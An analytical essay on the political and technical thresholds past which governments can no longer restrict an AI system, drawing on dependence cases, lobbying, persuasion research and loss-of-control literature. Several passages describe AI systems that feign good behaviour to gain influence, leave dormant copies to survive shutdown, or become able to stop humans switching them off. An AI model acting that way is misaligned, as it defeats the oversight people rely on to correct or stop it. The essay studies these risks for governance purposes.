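# The political and technical thresholds at which a society can no longer restrict an AI system

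## What it takes to restrict an AI system, and the two ways the ability can be lost

Restricting an AI system means putting a binding limit on it. Limits range from conditions on who may use the system and for what, to suspension, permanent shutdown, or a ban on building more systems like it. Governments hold such powers over many technologies, but the powers are useful only if they still work when needed. With AI systems, they could fail in two quite different ways.

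A society passes a political threshold when it can no longer be expected to adopt and enforce a given restriction on an AI system, even on strong evidence of danger. Suppose a system assigns hospital beds, clears payments and balances the electricity grid for a whole country, and strong evidence emerges that it is dangerous. It runs in three data centres at known locations, and engineers could cut the power to all three within hours. But nobody gives the order, because hospitals and banks no longer have any other way of working, and ministers expect that whoever gave it would be blamed for the immediate disruption.

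In a different case, the country has kept its old procedures and could manage without the system. Parliament votes for a shutdown and the police reach every known data centre by evening, but copies of the system keep running in places the authorities don't know about. The country has passed a technical threshold, the point after which a restriction would fail to stop the system even if the authorities ordered and fully carried it out.

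### Six steps from danger to shutdown

A restriction has to get through six steps, and a failure at any of them leaves the system running:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. The people with the power to decide agree that it is real and calls for a limit.
3. They adopt a binding rule.
4. Somebody enforces the rule, including against those who would rather ignore it.
5. The system physically stops or, under a milder limit, stops doing the forbidden thing.
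6. It stays stopped.

The political threshold concerns the first four steps and the technical threshold the last two, though the division is not exact. The political threshold is defined for cases where strong evidence exists, so a country fails permanently at noticing only if it could no longer take in the evidence when shown it, not if it just hasn't found the evidence yet. A failure of enforcement is political if inspectors and courts will not act, and technical if they do everything the rule requires and the system keeps running, for example because they cannot find the machines.

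People may recognise that an AI system is dangerous and still fail to restrict it, a possibility the safety literature discusses at some length. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from accident analysis to AI, describes human controllers who recognise that a system should be taken offline but refuse to do it, because they depend on the system or because powerful interests want it running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. The paper proposes testing whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, regardless of their formal right to withdraw.

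Staying stopped is a separate item on the list because a shutdown can succeed and later be undone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to a runaway system into containment, which halts it, and threat neutralisation, which removes it. Lifting containment before neutralisation is finished can undo the shutdown, since a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other devices. A government also fails at this last step if it switches a system off and gives in to complaints a month later. The US order that took a frontier model offline in June 2026 shows that a restriction can at least get as far as physically stopping the system.

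### A threshold for what, and for whom

Whether a society can still restrict an AI system depends on which system, which restriction, whose action, and what length of time is meant, so it makes little sense to ask whether society as a whole has passed a single threshold.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether major governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they come to want to. On this definition, the option remains if those governments could still impose sufficient restrictions once they judged further frontier development unacceptably risky. A less powerful state acting alone might have lost that ability long before, or never had it.

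The choice of restriction matters even more, because a country that can suspend one model could still have no prospect of achieving a worldwide ban on building a class of models. Suspending a model that runs on one company's servers takes an order and a company that obeys. Barnett's version of the ban, which builds on an earlier proposal for an international agreement, would prohibit training above a set amount of computation and gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Officials would have to track new chips from the factory onwards. States would also have to restrict research that makes the computation limit useless, and rival powers would have to verify all of this in each other's territory.

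How long a restriction must last matters because the technical requirements and political will both change over time. A ban on large training runs might be enough by itself for a few months. Barnett thinks anything longer would probably also need limits on research, since better methods keep lowering the computation needed for a given level of ability. Political will can return after an accident or an election, which is one reason some critics doubt that a political point of no return is a coherent idea.

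### Where a model physically is

How hard an AI system is to stop depends heavily on where its working parts are. The core of a current system is a trained model, which is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive.

Training produces a model's weights, and inference is running the model afterwards. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computation) to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. An installation of 100,000 chips is hard to hide, unlike a handful of chips, so Barnett argues for stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them. Rules often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went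 into training, as a rough stand-in for how powerful a model is. Regulators can count it before there is a model to test.

Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted system runs only on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users reach it over the internet without receiving the weights. An order to a few companies can end access to it. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

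For the restriction "nobody may run this model", a popular open-weight model is probably past the technical threshold within days of its release. This is almost never a disaster, because the model is almost never dangerous enough for anyone to want it gone. The threshold concerns whether a restriction would work, not whether it is needed. Offering a model only as a hosted service doesn't guarantee that the restriction would work either. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights over many chips and saves more along the way, and Barnett says that proving to an outsider that every copy is gone is an unsolved problem.

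### How the idea developed

The idea that people might have an off switch and be unable to use it is older than modern AI. Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired*, brought it to a wide readership. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had read a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the killings criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

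Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines make more of the decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results, without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. Eventually, the decisions that keep society going become too complex for people to make intelligently. At that stage nobody can just switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

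A society can cross the political threshold well before a shutdown would amount to suicide, which is the standard Kaczynski sets. Governments balk at much smaller harms, and one that refuses a shutdown for fear of a recession still leaves the system running. Kaczynski also describes another possibility, in which a tiny elite controls the large systems and the mass of people has no control over them. The elite could still shut the systems down, so whether that society has lost the ability to restrict its machines depends on who counts as the society.

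Joy's own argument is more technical. He thought robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology differed from earlier dangers because they could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, one robot can become many and get out of control. The essay therefore includes both thresholds, though Joy doesn't separate them. When he took his worries about humans merging with robots to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis seems to have been at peace with that, but read alongside Kaczynski's passage, his reply also describes fairly well how a society could gradually cross a political threshold without noticing.

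Nearly two decades later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described the drift in more detail through two stories. In the one he calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes institutions very good at meeting targets they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, and these measures gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. Reformers push back, and some states do slow down, but those states then fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a clear point at which most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a while.

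In the other story, "going out with a bang", training produces systems that seek influence. They behave well while that earns them influence, and stop behaving well once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano also describes a quieter variant, in which armies and bureaucracies automate until leaders may one day find that an order has no effect and that their emergency response fails in the same way.

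The quiet variant is hard to place on the list of six steps, and I think that difficulty is instructive. Leaders have noticed the problem, agreed to act and given the order, but the institutions that should carry it out are made of AI systems. A failure of enforcement would ordinarily count as political, but this one happens because machines do not obey. The more a state automates its enforcement, the less meaningful the distinction between the political and technical thresholds becomes. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave both kinds of reason why people could not undo a large enough delegation of work to AI: they would have no other options, and the system they had built could clearly stop them.

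In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo turned the idea into a claim about dates. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that people who plan their careers around the arrival of powerful AI are watching for the wrong event. What should matter to them is the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and this could come years before any AI system holds political power. He offers three examples:

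- A superhuman system is still confined, nobody knows how to align it with human intentions, and rival developers who cannot be persuaded in time are about to release their own.
- Weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
- Persuasion tools have so damaged public reasoning that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

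All three examples could happen while people still had the physical means to switch the machines off. In these examples, Kokotajlo's point of no return is mostly political. It also depends on the influence of a small set of actors. A few thousand worried researchers and campaigners could lose their influence while a major government kept all of its own, so his point of no return may come before the political threshold for a state. Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun.

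In 2025, Gabriel Alfour distinguished two points of no return, one hard and one soft. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when there are AI systems that people will not want to turn off, for instance because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the military or people's romantic lives. He has also described the soft point as the stage at which systems could in theory be turned off but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first.

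The two wordings describe different situations. Suppose that most citizens of most countries want a system gone, but no government will move first because each fears its rivals. The first wording doesn't apply, because people want to turn the system off, but the second does. The political threshold as defined above fits the second wording, because it depends on whether a restriction would be adopted and enforced, and popular wishes are only one influence on that.

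In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander combines the two kinds in one definition. He defines the point of no return as when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, either because it could do so at once or because it controls so much of government and the economy that humans can no longer coordinate to change course. He puts even odds on reaching that point within ten years of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, though he calls the number hand-wavy. A combined definition suits a forecast of catastrophe but is less useful for choosing what to protect, because a fund for backup hospital procedures and a register of AI chips guard against different failures.

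### Loss of control

Official documents, including California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, mostly use another term, loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing definitions of the term and found no agreed meaning. The definitions disagree, for example, about whether lost control can be regained. Stix and her colleagues propose degrees of loss of control instead. A "bounded" loss is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

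The most widely backed definition has moved in a similar direction. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley summit, described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The older wording remains in the new edition's glossary and in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

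The political and technical thresholds correspond only loosely to "extremely costly" and "impossible", respectively. Past the political threshold, a shutdown is still physically possible, but its cost often keeps anyone from ordering it. However, Bengio and colleagues confine their section to active loss of control, where AI systems themselves undermine human control. Dependence belongs to the passive kind, which comes from over-reliance and which a footnote sets aside. A system past the political threshold also need not be operating outside anyone's control. The company that owns it may still control it completely, while no government dares to interfere.

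The technical side fits no better. Each restriction has its own threshold, so shutting down whole power grids might still stop a system that raids on data centres could not. That system is past the technical threshold for raids, and regaining control of it is "extremely costly". Regaining control is "impossible" only when every restriction that anyone could carry out would fail.

Gruetzemacher builds a taxonomy on the two phrases, and their looseness hides a problem in it. He puts societies that are "unable to collectively decide" to shut their AI systems off under "extremely costly", the branch for which he thinks response plans are worth writing. Yet someone has to set a plan in motion, and these societies cannot make that decision. His remedy for such cases is the circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that people install beforehand and that trips without a vote. This lets a government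 take the political steps early, while it still can. But his circuit breakers are built for quick reset, and a country that cannot do without the system will want to reset them soon after they trip.

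## How dependence on an AI system raises the cost of switching it off

A country that relies on an AI system pays for every day without it, and a simple inequality describes the choice its officials face. They restrict a system when the harm they expect to avoid is greater than the cost of the restriction as they see it:

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

Officials deciding whether to restrict an AI system weigh how much the restriction would reduce the expected harm against what they expect it to cost. That cost rises as more people come to rely on the system, even if the danger does not change. Officials who would have ordered a shutdown one year may therefore refuse to order it five years later on the same evidence.

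The numbers in this example are invented. A system that assigns hospital beds and clears payments has a 2% chance of causing €500 billion of damage in the coming year. Switching it off for the year would remove that risk, avoiding an expected €10 billion of damage (2% of €500 billion).

| Use of the system (invented figures) | Cost of a year's shutdown | Expected harm avoided | Do officials order it? | Probability of harm at which a shutdown breaks even |
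| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials in a few hospitals | €1 billion | €10 billion | Yes | 0.2% |
| Most hospitals and banks | €40 billion | €10 billion | No | 8% |
| Nobody has another way of working | €600 billion | €10 billion | No | None, since the cost exceeds the whole harm |

The last column is the cost of the shutdown divided by €500 billion. At the middle stage, dependence has only raised the standard of evidence, and officials could still act if new tests convinced them that the risk was 10%. At the last stage, they would not act even if they were certain of disaster, so the country has passed the political threshold for this restriction. A real country would probably pass it earlier, because it is hard to prove that an unprecedented disaster is 60% or 80% likely.

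Officials decide whether to switch off an AI system based on the harm they think a shutdown would do. That harm is immediate, and the people affected know whom to blame, but nobody can point to a disaster that the shutdown prevented. Barnett expects the most visible harms of restricting AI to grow as it spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, even though he thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh them. Company lobbying can make these harms seem even greater.

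The danger an AI system poses can also grow as people use it more widely. A system that runs hospitals and power grids can do more damage when it fails than one that drafts emails. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems because nobody can foresee how faults will interact. Jackson expects AI agents to add to such accidents, and the resulting losses to reduce the benefits of using AI. Wider use can therefore raise both the danger of leaving a system on and the cost of switching it off. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical and don't settle which would rise faster, but they show that growing use need not always favour leaving a system on.

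### Firms and workers

A firm usually comes to depend on an AI system in small steps. Staff learn which requests work, managers build the system into routines, and eventually nobody keeps up the older method. Ending this dependence might take an afternoon for a programmer who can switch to a rival chatbot, or years for a firm that has let go of the people who knew the work.

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the US company OpenAI, over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI had responded to the concerns. Researchers treated the ban as a natural experiment and compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using public records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They subtracted the change elsewhere from the change in Italy over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

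Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries around the time Italy banned ChatGPT. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software (publishing a packaged version for others to install) fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban. The absolute drop was small, because only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day. Their broader coding activity did not fall significantly, and the effect on releases was gone by the third business day.

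A year later, the same two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which enlarged the sample to over 36,000 users and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. This time they found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced users, meaning those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing these users down, though it may just have been distracting them. Experienced users did slightly less routine work, such as resolving bug reports.

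Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found a different result over a longer period. In *Beyond Code*, they tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced code output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages, their measure of skill acquisition, by 8.4%. They argue that a few days are too short to capture software work, which moves through cycles of design, coding and testing. That seems right, so the losses measured during a brief outage could understate those from a long restriction.

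A government can easily bear even the larger estimated cost, and the ban was far from complete. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, still worked, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. People also looked for ways round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day. The number of people in Italy using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymising network, rose by roughly 9% over the week. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs or a switch to other chatbots had distorted their results and concluded that the effect was probably minor. A ban that people can get round costs less but also achieves less, so in the inequality C falls and p₁ moves back up towards p₀.

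ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it, and use at work has since spread. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that companies already using AI were giving more of their workers access to it. Almost a quarter of these companies said they made at least moderate use of AI agents, which take actions on their own.

Figures like these measure use rather than dependence. An employee who asks a chatbot for a summary every few months would barely notice its loss. Daily users are more likely to be dependent, although some could still manage without the tool. To estimate C, researchers would have to ask in a survey how much work would stop, how long it would take to restart, and whether anyone still knew the old way of doing it.

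### Governments and armed forces

Governments have to certify software for sensitive work, which slows both its adoption and its later replacement. The best-documented example is the Pentagon's removal of Claude, a family of models made by the US company Anthropic. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Staff used Claude to analyse intelligence, write software and help plan operations.

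Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the talks broke down. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline to phase out Anthropic's products, and the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March. The day after Hegseth's announcement, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so the military had to remove Claude while using it in a war.

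According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology and told contractors to stop using the company's products on defence work within the same period. The department's chief information officer could grant exemptions only for mission-critical activities with "no viable alternative", so the department could keep using Claude where it was hardest to replace.

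The Pentagon was slow to start replacing Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's work on data and AI, expected to need over a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off them. A Reuters story from the same week, Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), reported that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers complained that changing models would mean losing the AI agents they had built, and the head of one government contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

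Some of the people who had to carry out the order depended on Claude themselves. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that certain staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with the model. A chief information officer at one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. If enough officials delay, a restriction can fail without anyone openly refusing to enforce it.

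Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the transition was complete by September, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He added that Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had switched "months ago". On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement and more than five weeks past his deadline. In the BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, sources disagreed with Michael about the pace, describing Claude as embedded in Maven and in use against Iran as late as the week before.

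Michael had an obvious interest in presenting the move as smooth, while several of the BBC's sources were anonymous and some had already left government. The end date is better supported, because the department also confirmed it to a trade publication, in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The confirmation came after a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. The ruling may have helped complete the move by giving anyone still waiting for a reversal less reason to wait.

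The case counts against a strong version of the dependence argument. A huge organisation removed a deeply embedded system in the middle of a war, against the wishes of many of its users. But it was changing suppliers, with OpenAI, Google and xAI ready to take over, so it never had to fight without advanced AI. The department also didn't treat Claude as so dangerous that it had to be switched off immediately. A delay of seven months is tolerable in a dispute over contract terms, but it could be far too long if a system had begun to cause serious harm.

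### Personal attachment

People can also come to depend on an AI system as a companion or confidant. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites research documenting that millions of users treat AI companions as friends or partners. Attachment can grow over months of conversation, and unlike a work task, it may not transfer to an equally capable replacement.

OpenAI faced resistance from users who depended on GPT-4o when it withdrew the model, which had launched in May 2024 and been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option for paying users. Lai examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X during those days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described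 relying on it for work, and 6% did both. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected a larger set of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, made between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% said that no alternative was equivalent. These percentages may not be exact, because Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts into categories. Both studies also cover only people who chose to post under a protest hashtag, so they can explain why those people objected but not how common the objection was among all users.

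OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, described users in revolt again, and Wu's count of posts peaked around the retirement date, but OpenAI went ahead. By then, it said, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, and newer models offered more control over warmth and personality. That percentage probably understates how many people would have liked to keep the model, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Even so, the February protest failed despite being louder than the successful one in August, most likely because far fewer people were still using the model.

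The retirement was not a complete shutdown either, because OpenAI kept the models available to software developers through its programming interface, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI was also making a commercial decision about its own product, so its reversal in August is weak evidence about what a government would do if it believed a model was dangerous.

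Still, the episode points to a difficulty specific to emotional attachment. The excessive agreeableness that may harm a companion's users also makes them fight to keep it, so the danger and the difficulty of removing it grow together. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) includes a researcher's warning that tuning a model for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety problem in its own right. OpenAI had itself listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5.

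The way a company withdraws a model also seems to affect how difficult the withdrawal is. Lai found that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of users' rights, and concluded that the process of change can matter as much as the result. In February OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice, but a government facing an emergency may not be able to give any.

### Substitutes and fallbacks

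Italian programmers, Pentagon analysts and GPT-4o's admirers all kept access to other language models. The three cases therefore show how disruptive it is to lose one model while competitors remain, and the disruption was manageable each time. Losing all language models would be far more disruptive, but none of these cases shows by how much.

If a model is dangerous because of a flaw in its own training, officials can suspend it and let customers move to a rival. But if the danger comes from something that all leading models share, the rivals are no safer, and officials have to restrict them too. A government that had successfully practiced suspending single models might have learned little about how to restrict all of them.

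Fallback arrangements more reliably make an AI system easier to switch off. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. The department now buys from several suppliers, which makes each supplier's model easier to drop. But this does not help the department work without AI, and reliance on AI in general may be growing. One US official told Vincent that staff are not allowed to bring work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once.

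Suspending a whole class of AI systems is less disruptive if organisations have people who can still do the work another way. A hospital could keep paper procedures and practise using them for a day each year. Jackson argues for this kind of resilience on competitive grounds, since firms and countries that recover quickly from AI accidents will keep more of AI's benefits. The same preparation would help if the government deliberately switched off the hospital's AI system, because staff would already know how to work without it. However, backup staff and drills cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

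### Stopping new systems while keeping old ones

A ban on developing new systems avoids much of this problem, because it can leave present uses alone. Under Barnett's proposed ban on large training runs, people could keep running existing models, so hospitals would keep their scheduling software and programmers their assistants. He recommends allowing this partly because it would reduce the ban's material harm and the political opposition to it. The #keep4o campaigners might have welcomed such a ban, since they were asking OpenAI to keep an old model.

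Such a ban would still hurt investors, who have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and the public, who would give up whatever medical or scientific advances better systems might bring. Present uses are sure to continue only if inspectors can tell whether chips are running an old model or training a new one. Barnett writes that if rival states don't trust the monitoring, they might power down their AI chips as a last resort and let each other's inspectors confirm it. That would also shut down the software hospitals rely on.

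Keeping today's models may not be enough for armed forces. Michael objected to relying on one supplier because its model might fall behind the frontier and leave American troops with inferior tools. A military that thinks this way wants a model at least as good as its opponents', so how harmful it considers a freeze depends heavily on whether those opponents would freeze too.

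## How lobbying, persuasion and rivalry between states weaken support for binding limits

A government can fail to restrict an AI system even when it could easily do without it. Companies that profit from the system may block a law restricting it, and ministers may be unwilling to pass one because of competition with other states.

### Lobbying and election money

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because the people who run them believe in what they are building and stand to gain enormously from it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts the total from the companies' own filings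 at only $5.79 million and attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Some of these companies, including Anthropic, lobby for more oversight, so the totals don't measure opposition to limits.

Much larger sums went into the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation of AI, is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that it had $125 million in funding from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional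 candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published with two of the races still uncalled. The wins are weak evidence of influence, since many of those candidates held safe seats and had no real record on AI.

Public First, a rival network that supports stricter regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Both sides therefore had money in these elections, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, had told POGO in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

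Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind New York's AI law. He lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June, after the group spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him. The winner, Micah Lasher, told the AI companies on both sides that he would not take his cues from either of them, as Fortune (2026) reported.

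The win also hurt Leading the Future in other ways. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation. In November, Darline Graham lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina after the group had spent over $4.1 million supporting her. The group also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida but endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

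A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to regulate AI, and a count of the industry's wins and losses would miss that effect. But Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress now worry more about voters than about pro-AI spending.

The industry's allies have had mixed results with legislation too. They mainly want pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on such state laws, according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*. President Trump then tried an executive order, but several of the steps it required had stalled by the spring of 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a trade. States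 would be barred for three years from regulating how models are built, and the largest developers would have to submit to outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). By December Trahan had a new bill that leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte had not signed on to it.

Opponents of regulation have done much better at blocking federal limits, which is far easier because they have to win at only one stage of the legislative process. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats in the new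 Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every one of them supported a bill, they would still need four Republican senators to bring it to a vote. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Companies can also support a law while keeping its powers narrow. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has privately shared with members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could halt a model only if officials could foresee a disaster in the near future that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The disaster would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington,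 and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Courts are a reasonable safeguard against arbitrary orders, but the bill would set a high standard of evidence for dangers that may be hard to prove before they happen.

### Persuasion by AI systems

AI companies could also use their own products to turn the public against limits. Barnett raises this possibility and cites one documented case, in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. The potential effect of such efforts depends partly on how persuasive AI systems are.

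Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested whether language models could change the political views of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved by 9.4 points in the average condition. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

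The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or moral appeals, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, but nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

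Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small open-weight model with a second model that chose the most persuasive of several possible replies. This made the small model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Rules that stopped only the big hosted systems from doing political persuasion would therefore leave a cheap alternative available.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared models arguing for conspiracy theories with models arguing against them, and concluded that people are not naturally better at resisting the misleading arguments. However, later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. One frontier model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Developers can apparently build in some protection,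 but that helps little if the developer is the one doing the persuading.

If one voter in twenty had a conversation like this about a proposed AI law, the 9.4-point effect measured in the experiment would move average support across the electorate by about half a point. A month later, the shift would be about a fifth of a point if the effect faded as it did for GPT-4o. Opponents could run the same kind of campaign in the other direction. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-heavy political discussions outside a paid survey. A company that adjusted an assistant people already use every day would not have to recruit an audience, but these experiments don't test that.

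*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with AI had sizable effects on behaviour such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The size of the effect on people's attitudes did not predict the size of the effect on their behaviour, so experiments that measure attitudes could overstate or understate how AI persuasion would affect turnout, protest or votes.

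### A state that needs its citizens less

Lobbying and propaganda work on a political system in which citizens still have power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove the reasons why they have it. Applied to the state, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments depend on people's work and the taxes on it. Labour has received about 60% of US national output for over a century.
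2. As AI replaces human labour, more of the income goes to whoever owns the AI systems, and the state comes to live mainly on taxes on AI profits.
3. Such a state has little financial reason to keep its citizens represented. If machines also do the work, a strike no longer stops anything.
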